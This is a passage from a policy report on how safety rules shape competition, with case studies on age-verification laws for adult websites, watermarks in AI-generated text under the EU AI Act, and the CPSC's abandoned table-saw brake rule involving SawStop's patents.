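The points for Pornhub and XVideos are not comparable because each search term has its own scale. Pornhub started with about three times as many searches, so for every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, there were about 147 and 148 afterwards. XVideos caught up with Pornhub, but its gain of 48 was less than a third of Pornhub's loss of 153.

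The researchers published their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick the method that gave the most striking result. This protection was only partial, because they had already studied Louisiana, and they later shortened the list of search terms and dropped a planned test. They also ran 800 variations of the analysis for each term. The direction of the effect held in at least 98% of them for both sites, but in only 81% for VPNs. All the exceptions came from variations that measured the effect from the date the law passed instead of the date it came into force. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same changes for the two sites and VPNs.

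Pornhub had blocked access in most of these states, so the 51% mainly measures the effect of a market leader withdrawing. Louisiana is a better test of the age check itself because Pornhub stayed open there. The state's system showed the site only whether a visitor was over 18, yet searches for Pornhub still fell by 35 to 37 points, about as much as in the states overall. One state is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a fairly private check can make a site lose much of its audience.

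Searches are only a proxy for visits. Worldwide, weekly searches for the two sites correlated with estimates of their traffic by Similarweb, a market research firm (0.84 and 0.81). But search data miss people who use a bookmark or type in the address, can place VPN users in the wrong state, and do not show users' ages. They also do not show whether someone who searched for Pornhub used the site or gave up after finding it blocked.

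### How people spent their time

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 American computers and phones. The records assign each device to a fixed home location, even when its owner uses a VPN. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions,

- 50 were on sites that never restricted access
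- 30 stayed on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites
- 10 were no longer spent on adult sites.

The restricted sites thus lost 20 of their 50 hours. Most of their traffic had been Pornhub's. In the two-firm example, every customer who left went to the rival, but here only half of the lost time went to rivals. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches. Time on XVideos rose by about a third, less than would be expected from searches, and time on XNXX rose by about a fifth.

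Brown and colleagues found that nearly all the time visitors moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. They found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25, although critics often warn that age-check laws push people towards obscure and more dangerous sites.

The VPN figure is the least direct of the four. The researchers could not see whether visitors were using a VPN, so they attributed all the remaining time on restricted sites to VPNs. Some of that time may have come from people who passed a check or were reading the notice that the site was closed, though the researchers expect this share to be small. The records also exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop or laptop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones.

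A bigger limitation is that the panel contains only adults, while the laws are meant to protect children. The indirect evidence on children is mixed. Adults under 25 got around the blocks more often than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might too. But use fell more on computers in households with children than in those without.

### What happened in Britain

XVideos gained visitors in America by ignoring the law, but lost them in Britain, where the ten most popular sites all introduced checks. Visits fell by 47% at XVideos and 39% at xHamster soon after the deadline for checks, according to Similarweb data in News Sniffer's *UK traffic to popular porn sites slumps after age checks introduced*. X and Reddit also began checking ages for adult material but saw no such fall. People visit them for many other reasons, and their follower lists and discussion groups are harder to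 replace than free videos.

Pornhub said its UK visitors had fallen by 77% since age checks began. The real fall is probably smaller, because British visitors who use a VPN appear to be in other countries. A security researcher quoted in the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* said that one VPN provider's downloads had risen 1,800%, but he thought the other missing visitors had moved to sites without checks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported a fall of almost a third in visits to pornography sites, according to heise online's *Online age check leads to less traffic on porn sites*.

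Evidence of gains at non-complying sites is weaker. Neowin's *Ofcom investigates more porn sites for age check failures* reports that Ofcom was investigating five companies whose 22 or more sites together had over 8 million monthly British visitors, significantly more than before the deadline. But Ofcom chose these sites partly for their audience, so they don't show how traffic changed at the average site without checks. In July 2026, Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* described sharp falls in traffic at many sites with checks and said only that "some" of those without had become more popular. None of these figures comes from tracking individual visitors from one site to another.

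### Whether enforcement narrowed the gap

Ofcom opened its first investigations within days of the deadline, and by July 2026 it had opened 23, covering 88 services. In February of that year it imposed its largest fine until then, £1.35 million, on 8579 LLC. Ofcom considers a company's size and turnover when setting fines (Ofcom, 2026), and in June it fined First Time Videos only £80,000.

Several companies complied or withdrew from the UK after Ofcom acted. In May, Ofcom reported that Youngtek Solutions had added age checks to all four of its sites. Fapello blocked British visitors but still had to pay £630,000 for its earlier conduct and for ignoring a request for information. Late in the year Ofcom fined four more providers a total of £875,000, and all the sites involved now block British visitors, according to Cybernews.

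Enforcement has therefore narrowed the gap among popular sites. By July 2026, 64 of the top 100 had checks and another ten blocked British visitors, according to figures from Ofcom's report cited in Assodigitale's *Regno Unito, aumentano i controlli sull'età online*. About a quarter did neither. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services, so the 88 under investigation are less than 0.5% of the total. Many of the others must be tiny, but they aren't necessarily hard to find. In Ofcom's tests, 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to pornography sites with no checks or other protections.

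The results for children, whom the law is meant to protect, are better than one would expect from the number of sites without checks. About 8% of the 8- to 14-year-olds in Ofcom's study tried to reach pornography, and half of them reached only sites with checks. The study excludes older teenagers, who are probably more determined to get past a check.

Enforcement was also slow. Fapello operated without adequate checks for four months after the deadline, and Ofcom didn't fine it until almost a year after the deadline. Whether such a fine deters other sites depends on how much they can earn in the meantime, which Ofcom's announcements don't show.

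### The case for checking the device

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, complied with Britain's age-check rules for about six months. On 2 February 2026, it closed its sites to British visitors who had not already verified their age. It argues that checks on individual sites drive people to competitors that ignore the law. In a letter to Parliament, it said that non-complying sites held seven of the top ten search results for "free porn", according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026).

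Aylo wants phones and computers to check their owner's age once and pass the result to every site. People would not have to send identity documents to each pornography site, and they could not avoid the check by using a VPN to change their apparent location. In May 2026, after Apple began asking British users to confirm their age on their devices, Aylo reopened its sites to people with up-to-date iPhones and iPads. It was the first time the company had returned to a market it had left over an age-verification law, according to 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again*.

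Ofcom accepts part of this argument. It expects app stores and makers of devices and operating systems to do more, and it is working with Google and Bing to make sites without checks harder to find. But it insists that every pornography site introduce its own checks without delay. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's checks met the legal standard.

An age signal from the device would not solve the problem Aylo complains about most, which is people switching to sites that ignore the law. Brown and colleagues point out that the signal could reduce the use of VPNs, but that those sites could ignore it as well. Apple's system also turns on web filters for everyone who has not confirmed that they are an adult, and a filter can block a foreign site without its cooperation, provided the filter recognises the site. Device checks would also move much of the cost of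 verification from Aylo to companies like Apple, so Aylo has a commercial reason to support them whether or not they protect children better.

### Why other markets may differ

Visitors moved easily to sites that didn't comply because switching was free, the age check stopped them before they saw anything, and regulators struggled to reach many of the noncompliant sites. Few products combine all three conditions. Drivers, for example, don't have to upload identification to benefit from a stronger car door, and a carmaker without local dealers can't quickly offer a substitute for a banned model.

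The case is also unusual because many people who would happily show identification to open a bank account are too embarrassed to show it to a pornography site. Adult visitors gain nothing from the check, which exists to protect children, whereas buyers of a safer car or a more reliable chatbot may be willing to pay extra.

Regulators have more power over businesses that depend on local companies. Under the British law, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers stop serving a site, or to make internet providers block it, as GRC Report's *UK Regulator Hits Adult Site With £800,000 Fine* explains. A company that sells subscriptions would struggle to survive without its payment provider. These threats matter less to a free site with foreign advertisers, and they would matter even less for open-weight AI models, which people can download once and run on their own computers.

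## Watermarks in AI-written text: why a firm may not want to be the only one

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words that an AI model writes. Someone with the right software can later use it to recognise the text. Unlike an age check, a watermark requires nothing from the customer, and it costs the developer very little to run. But some people don't want anyone to know they used a chatbot, and they can easily switch to a competitor that doesn't watermark its text. Almost all of the safety tax is therefore displacement, meaning the loss of customers to competitors.

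### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. In an example adapted from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of coming next. The choice between them makes little difference to the reader.

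A watermark replaces the random number with one that depends on a secret key and the few words that come before. A simple version has three steps:

1. A formula combines the key with the preceding words and gives each candidate word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

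In the weather example, the model draws the same word twice half the time, and that word has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is 75%. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. The model still writes "overcast" as often as "grey", because the scores change whenever the preceding words do.

The detector uses the same key to recompute the scores, then counts the ones. Suppose a text has 200 words, each involving a choice like the one above. Without a watermark, it would have about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. With the watermark, it would have about 125. Only about one unmarked text in 4,000 would reach 125 by chance. Short passages provide much weaker evidence. In a 40-word text, the watermark would produce about 25 ones instead of 20, and 8% of unmarked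 texts would have at least 25.

Whoever runs the detector has to choose a cutoff. In this example, flagging every 200-word text with at least 117 ones will catch about 89% of the marked texts and wrongly flag about 1% of the unmarked texts. A higher cutoff would reduce false accusations but miss more marked texts.

A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices, but in real text often only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so it can't carry the watermark. The same is true of much computer code. Editing weakens the pattern, and a complete rewrite removes it. Even a clear detection shows only that the model was probably involved, since a person may have written the original and asked the model to translate it.

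### The watermark OpenAI did not release

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark and was withholding it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one, according to the report as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The newspaper put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9% on substantial amounts of ChatGPT text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns*. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every text would catch 100% of ChatGPT's.

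OpenAI had also run two surveys in April 2023, according to the newspaper's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. In the first, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that a watermark was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another company's model.

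In the earlier two-firm example, suppose the watermark costs nothing but drives 30% of A's customers to B. A's profit falls from $10,000 to $7,000, and B's rises to $13,000. The survey probably doesn't justify a figure that high. People can use ChatGPT less without leaving it, and they often don't do what they say they will in surveys. The survey question was also about a rival without a watermark, so the answers don't show how many people would object if every company had one.

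OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that its watermark was very accurate and survived light paraphrasing, but that someone could defeat it by having another model reword the text. It also worried that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and it considered fake images and audio more urgent. It pointed out that even a low false positive rate produces many errors when a detector checks a lot of text. If a university ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

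None of these reasons depends on what competitors do, and the update does not mention losing users. The survey shows that OpenAI had looked into that risk, but not how much the risk influenced the decision.

### Google's early start

Google began watermarking text without waiting for its competitors. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a method called SynthID-Text in the journal *Nature* in 2024, and Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini chatbot since that year, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. The method resembles the simple version above but puts the candidate words through several rounds.

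Google DeepMind tested whether the watermark made answers worse by using it for part of Gemini's live traffic and comparing how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers with and without it. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference. In a separate test, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

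Users' ratings of the answers are good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the product worse, but weak evidence about whether users would switch to a rival without one. A user who likes an answer may still object to a teacher or employer being able to trace it to a chatbot. Google's decision does show that at least one large company thought the risk of going first was acceptable. That risk may have been small, because students have little reason to avoid a hidden mark that their teachers can't check for.

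Google DeepMind later also released the software, so other developers could add the watermark to their own models with their own keys. This family of methods began at OpenAI, where in 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed what he believes was the first watermark for language models. He recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he never published a paper on it, and that other researchers had moved beyond his scheme by the time he sat down to write one.

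### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that provides generative AI systems to the EU market to mark the text, images, audio and video they produce so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the type of content.

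The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act that summer, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*. Companies with new generative systems still had to start marking at once, while systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works*.

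A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the law, which also binds companies that refuse to sign the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reports. The code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The law exempts systems to the extent that they only help with standard editing, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code.

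The duty to mark text is separate from the duty to tell readers about it. Publishers must disclose some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a watermark.

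California's AI Transparency Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't stop American users from getting unmarked text.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI complied

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and announced in August that new Claude models would watermark their text, citing the AI Act. The law applies only in Europe, but Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It has since extended the watermark to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models. On six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

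OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own watermark, textGrain. It said it would turn the watermark on over the following weeks for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but only in the EU. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some of those models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex*, 2026).

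| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where chatbot users get marked text | Worldwide | EU only |
| Businesses that build on the models | Always get marked text from supported models | Choose whether to mark text |
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible groups such as regulators, media and researchers, plus some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

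Both companies say the watermark does not noticeably affect their models' speed or writing quality. Anthropic adds that it requires no extra tokens, so the price stays the same. These are the companies' own tests, so the ratings from Gemini are useful support.

OpenAI's published detection rates are well below the 99.9% in the 2024 report. In one set of tests with a target of 1% false positives, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, according to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. In another test on 400-token passages, changing a tenth of the words reduced detection from 92% to 66%. The 99.9% figure was for longer texts and a different method, so the gap does not mean that OpenAI's technology got worse. But the lower rates do mean that many of the technical objections OpenAI raised in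 2024 were still valid when it adopted the watermark.

### Whether the mandate removes the penalty for going first

In the two-firm model, a mandate that binds every seller eliminates the penalty for going first, so Firm A would keep the $3,000 it could lose by adding a watermark alone.

The timing of OpenAI's decision fits this argument but is weak evidence for it. The company had a tool ready in about 2023 and did not put a text watermark into ChatGPT until the law required one from its main competitors too. But it would have had to obey the law whatever its reason for holding back. Its choice to leave the watermark off elsewhere is equally ambiguous. OpenAI says that it wants to give people a choice and that the technology still has significant limitations, but a firm afraid of losing customers would also have left it off.

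Even in Europe, the disadvantage of being the only firm to watermark didn't disappear immediately. New models had to watermark their output from August, but existing systems had four more months, so a company that launched a model in August could be competing with unmarked ones. In TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one*, a columnist predicted that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers" unless the other large companies quickly added watermarks too. He described Claude as the only one of the three big chatbots with a text watermark, although Google says it watermarks text from the Gemini app.

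Outside Europe, the law doesn't remove the disadvantage of being the only firm to watermark. Americans get watermarked text from Claude but not from ChatGPT. OpenAI asked its users about this situation in 2023, with the roles reversed. OpenAI can confine its watermark to the EU and Anthropic so far can't, so OpenAI has a modest commercial advantage that doesn't depend on how well either watermark works.

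Coverage is also incomplete inside Europe, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers without a watermark. Enforcement may be uneven as well. Desmarais notes that neither the law nor the code sets a measurable standard for how reliably a detector must work. OpenAI's method lets a developer decide how much of the natural variety in a model's word choices to use for the watermark. A company that wanted to keep customers who hide their use of AI could use very little, producing a faint pattern that meets the wording of the law but rarely survives an edit. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but the incentive will remain until regulators specify a test.

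News coverage of Anthropic's watermark includes complaints and predictions, but no count of customers who left. Some of the complaints may overestimate the effect. Writers objected that the watermark would mark work they had only asked Claude to correct, and Anthropic replied that it often can't be detected when Claude makes only a few corrections. Programmers, who are important Claude customers, have less to worry about because the watermark barely affects code. Some business customers may want the watermark because it can help them meet their own obligations under European law.

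Researchers could use the difference between the two companies' policies to measure the losses. Once both mark text in the EU, a European can't avoid a watermark by moving from Claude to ChatGPT, but an American still can. If watermarks drive people away, Claude should lose more users to ChatGPT in the United States than in Europe, relative to its size in each, especially among people who use it for essays and other prose. Browsing records like those Brown and colleagues used for adult websites could show this. Researchers would have to allow for new models, price changes and anything else that affected the two regions differently.

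### Whether a watermark gives its owner leverage

Companies do not all need the same text watermark to sell in Europe. If they did, its owner could charge for it. In the earlier licensing example, the highest royalty A could charge was the amount B would save by giving up its own method. A text watermark costs so little to run that B would save almost nothing, and the basic idea has been public for years. Anthropic could build on Google's published method with its own key. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, OpenAI developed an alternative that it says matched or outperformed Google's SynthID-Text in its own tests, and it plans to release the technology as open source. Outside researchers have not yet confirmed the comparison, but OpenAI can avoid depending on Google even if SynthID-Text performs better.

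Google may have had more influence by showing that marking text was feasible. Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible, and by the time companies signed the code, Google had been marking Gemini's text for about two years. A large competitor would have struggled to argue that nobody could do it. But when Google signed the code, it warned that adding more rules while the technology was still developing could harm Europe's competitiveness, so it does not appear to have wanted a stricter rule in order to hurt its rivals.

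Google's position is stronger in images and audio. OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners in watermarking that works across systems. A common watermark becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because a newspaper can check for one mark instead of a dozen. If regulators treated compatibility with SynthID as the test of an "interoperable" mark, Google would gain some control over what its competitors must do. This leverage is only a possibility so far, since OpenAI's announcement calls the arrangement a partnership and mentions no fee.

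For text, controlling the detector probably matters more than owning the watermarking method. Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors cannot recognise text from each other's models, so a university that wanted to check essays would need access from every major provider. Each provider could decide whether to grant it and what to charge. The European code limits this power, since Anthropic says its commitments under the code include access for regulators, the media, fact-checkers and educational organisations.

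A company may profit from its watermark detector, but when more teachers, editors and employers can run it, people who write with the company's model have more reason to switch to one that leaves no watermark.

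## SawStop: a patented safety brake and a rule that was never adopted

Google's text watermark gives it little power over competitors, because they can build their own. SawStop, an American table saw maker, was in a stronger position because it held patents on a brake that stops the blade on contact with skin. In 2003, its founders asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on every new table saw. The CPSC proposed such a rule twice and abandoned it in 2025.

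### How the brake works

A table saw has a flat top with a spinning circular blade sticking up through it. The user pushes wood towards the blade by hand and can lose a finger if their hand slips.

Steve Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented the brake in 1999. It puts a small voltage on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so the voltage changes when a finger touches the teeth. The saw then jams an aluminium block into the blade, which stops in less than five milliseconds and drops below the table. Adler (2017), in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, recounts that Gass tested the brake on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a plaster.

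Each stop ruins the blade and uses up a brake cartridge, at a cost of roughly $125 to $185. SawStop estimated that this happens about once every nine years of use. Wet wood and aluminium also conduct electricity, so users can switch the brake off to cut them.

The test in CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) moves a probe that stands in for a finger into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second. The blade may cut no deeper than 3.5 mm, which gives the saw about 3.5 milliseconds to react. UL, an organisation that writes safety standards, found in its research that cuts deeper than 4 mm tend to need much more medical care. The CPSC set the limit half a millimetre lower to account for the outer layer of skin.

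The rule would have allowed any method that passed the test. The CPSC's test also differed from the one SawStop requested. The 2003 petition asked for a similar depth of cut, an eighth of an inch, but at less than a third of the speed.

### From the first licensing talks to the withdrawal

Gass first tried to license the brake to established saw makers. Several years of talks produced no agreement, so he and his partners petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 and began selling their own saws in November 2004. The CPSC did not formally start work on a rule until 2011. Its membership had changed in the meantime, and at one critical point it had too few members to act.

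Bosch then developed a competing saw, the REAXX, which uses a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. In CPSC tests it cut the probe by 1.8 to 2.5 mm, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 mm for SawStop's saw. In July 2015 SawStop filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. The trade commission found that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents, and in January 2017 it barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw.

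Three months later, the CPSC voted three to two for the first full proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017). TTS Tooltechnic Systems, a German company, bought SawStop the same year. In October 2023 the CPSC voted three to one for a revised proposal.

At a hearing in February 2024, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect. In May the company sued Felder, another saw maker, over three other patents. The CPSC withdrew the proposed rule on 20 August 2025.

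### What the CPSC expected the rule to cost and save

In 2017 the CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 54,800 injuries a year that needed medical treatment, and that the rule would produce net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. The 2023 figures were 49,176 injuries and $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion in net benefits.

The 2023 proposal gives separate estimates for portable bench saws, larger contractor saws, and the heavy cabinet saws found in workshops. The total cost below includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw.

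| Type of saw | Added manufacturing cost | Total cost per saw | Cost of injuries over the saw's life | Fall in yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $193–$651 | $338–$1,210 | $3,503 | 19–57% |
| Contractor | $321–$1,002 | $531–$1,376 | $5,750 | 12–30% |
| Cabinet | $321–$1,002 | $576–$1,276 | $12,865 | 7–16% |

The injuries cost an average of about $80,650 each. Pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued using jury awards in product liability cases, accounts for 69% of the total. Amputations are 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost.

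For bench saws, which make up most of the market, the range in estimated net benefits reflects a disagreement about how much prices would rise. The low estimate of the increase is SawStop's own forecast, adjusted for inflation, and the high one comes from the Power Tool Institute, a trade association of its rivals. Moving from the low estimate to the high one reduces the net benefit of each bench saw by 28%, from $3,165 to $2,293. It also cuts the number of bench saws sold by almost half, and the CPSC counts benefits only for saws that people buy. Lost sales therefore account for more of the range than the lower benefit per saw does.

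The published totals are also somewhat too high. The CPSC assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries, but in its final calculation it counted the full cost as prevented. Using 90% throughout gives net benefits of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

A more serious problem is that a cheaper device may already have prevented many of the injuries. Since 2010, a voluntary industry standard has required an improved blade guard that is easier to remove and refit. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws with the old guards. In a 2019 update, CPSC staff acknowledged that this result, if correct, would substantially reduce the rule's net benefits. In its 2023 proposal, the CPSC conceded that the net benefits could be slightly negative.

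The CPSC had good reasons to doubt the study. It covered a single year, the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of the injuries, and buyers of newer saws may be more careful people. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although saws with the new guards had become the majority by then. A sevenfold difference in risk should have produced a visible decline. The likely explanation is that users take the guards off, as they must for some cuts. In the 2017 study, the guard was off in 22 of the 25 cases involving saws with the new type.

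### Sales and small manufacturers

To predict sales, CPSC staff assumed that manufacturers would pass the whole cost on to buyers, then estimated how many people would not buy a saw as a result. Total sales would fall by 17% under the low cost estimate and by about half under the high one. The price of the cheapest bench saws would more than double, to $400 or more.

The proposed rule would have covered imports, so manufacturers couldn't have avoided it by moving abroad. It would not have covered the millions of saws already in use or the ones people build themselves. Mohorovic (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission’s Proposed Mandatory Rule*, predicted that more people would build table saws from hand-held circular saws, which is far more dangerous. This would displace users from a safe product to an unregulated one. The CPSC accepted that this might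 happen but did not estimate how often.

SawStop's saws already had the brake, so a mandate would have added almost nothing to their cost but hundreds of dollars to the cost of each rival saw. Salop and Scheffman describe this situation in their theory of raising rivals' costs.

The CPSC expected small manufacturers to fare worse. Seven of the 23 companies supplying the American market counted as small. The CPSC treated any effect above 1% of a firm's revenue as potentially significant, and table saws brought in roughly 1% to 8% of revenue at the few firms that gave figures. Redesigning a model would cost $100,000 to $700,000 and take one to three years. Small firms would also need a licence, since few could afford to invent their own system. The CPSC concluded that those unable to get one would probably stop selling table saws in the United States.

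The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, went further. Its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) predicted, as its 2017 letter had, that most or all small makers would leave the market. Such predictions depend heavily on what companies say they will do, and companies that oppose a rule have a reason to sound pessimistic. For most of these firms, leaving the market would mean dropping a minor product line, not closing down.

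### Whether the rule would have created a monopoly

The National Association of Manufacturers testified that the rule would in effect create a monopoly (NAM, *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers*). Mohorovic had given the same warning in 2017, when he wrote that only one company could make a compliant saw without facing a patent claim. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) cites SawStop's more than 100 patents and accuses the company of exploiting the rulemaking.

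Supporters of the rule replied that the manufacturers had created the problem themselves. The National Consumers League's *Fact sheet about table saws* notes that manufacturers had more than 16 years to license the technology or develop their own. Adler added that saws could detect a finger in other ways, such as with cameras or heat sensors.

Gass spent years offering the brake to manufacturers before he had a saw of his own to sell, but he later refused to license it. Letters that Grizzly, a rival manufacturer, submitted to the CPSC show this refusal, although Grizzly chose which letters to disclose. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, quotes a 2011 letter in which Gass explains that SawStop would earn less from Grizzly's royalties than from selling the same number of saws itself. He promised to license every manufacturer on equal terms if the CPSC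 required the technology. When Grizzly asked again in August 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

In the royalty arithmetic at the start of this report, Firm B had no reason to buy a licence until the law required the feature. According to SawStop's letters, the feature's owner may also have no reason to license it if customers choose its product because rivals lack the feature. Stanley Black & Decker, the company behind DeWalt tools, told the CPSC that this was why SawStop had refused licences to it, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009.

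Other designs were technically possible, but it is doubtful that companies could sell them without infringing SawStop's patents. Bosch's saw moved the blade out of the way by a different method and left it undamaged, yet it still infringed. Felder's system senses a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down. It was available only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, and SawStop's lawsuit made its future availability uncertain. The lawsuit doesn't prove that Felder's design infringes, but a small manufacturer that wanted to invent its own system would have had to budget for a similar one. The CPSC knew of no other company that had sold a saw with such a system in the United States.

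The figure of 100 patents is a poor measure of whether competitors are kept out, because expired patents block no one and a single valid patent is enough if nobody can design around it. Most of the 100 have expired, according to the construction magazine ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*, although the patent that Howard offered to give up runs until 2033. At the February hearing, Howard said he knew of no other SawStop patents that would prevent companies from developing this type of technology. "We are not a gatekeeper," he said. The suit against Felder three months later made that assurance hard to rely on.

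### The demand for fair licences

Shortly before the 2017 vote, lawyers for Stanley Black & Decker asked the CPSC to make SawStop commit to a binding promise to license its patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. Companies often make this promise when an industry body writes their patented technology into a voluntary standard. The patent owner accepts a reasonable royalty, which a court can set if the parties disagree, and gives up the right to block sales by anyone willing to pay it.

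Adler rejected the demand. He saw no legal authority for the CPSC to impose such terms, expected years of argument over the right rate, and suspected that the demand might be meant to cause delay. Stanley belonged to the trade association that opposed the rule, so it stood to gain whether the demand led to a cheaper licence or to no rule.

He also argued that the CPSC already had a royalty rate it could use. In their petition, SawStop's founders had pledged to charge royalties of no more than 8% of a saw's wholesale price. At that rate, the CPSC expected royalties of $37 to $57 for a typical bench saw, $99 to $136 for a contractor saw and $187 to $223 for a cabinet saw, for an industry total of $30 million to $35 million a year.

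Stanley had a reasonable objection to SawStop's fee, which was a percentage of the price of the whole saw rather than a payment for the brake. The extra parts cost an estimated $58 to $74, so the royalty on a cabinet saw would be about three times the cost of those parts. Still, even $35 million a year in royalties is small compared with the CPSC's estimate of roughly $4 billion for the cost of the injuries. An 8% royalty would have annoyed competitors, but it would not have undermined the case for the rule.

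Nobody could hold SawStop to its promised 8% royalty, and Adler admitted in a footnote that the CPSC's analysis would probably no longer hold if the company broke its word. By 2023, the CPSC could no longer estimate what a licence would cost. It left royalties out of its comparison of costs and benefits because they move money between companies without using up resources. That is standard practice for measuring the effect on society as a whole, but a small manufacturer would still have to pay its competitor an unknown amount on every saw.

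Stanley renewed its demand in 2024. SawStop could have met it with a binding promise that, like its offer of the single patent, applied only if the rule took effect. SawStop declined, which left it free to charge more than 8%, or to refuse licences altogether, once its rivals had no legal alternative.

### How SawStop did without a mandate

SawStop built a successful business without the rule. ENR reports that SawStop dominates the market for saws with this kind of protection and that major contractors widely require them. Most small contractors and hobbyists have not adopted these saws. The cheapest SawStop costs about $900, while comparable bench saws without the brake cost $129 to $599. In 2017, CPSC staff described the combined market share of SawStop and Bosch as relatively small.

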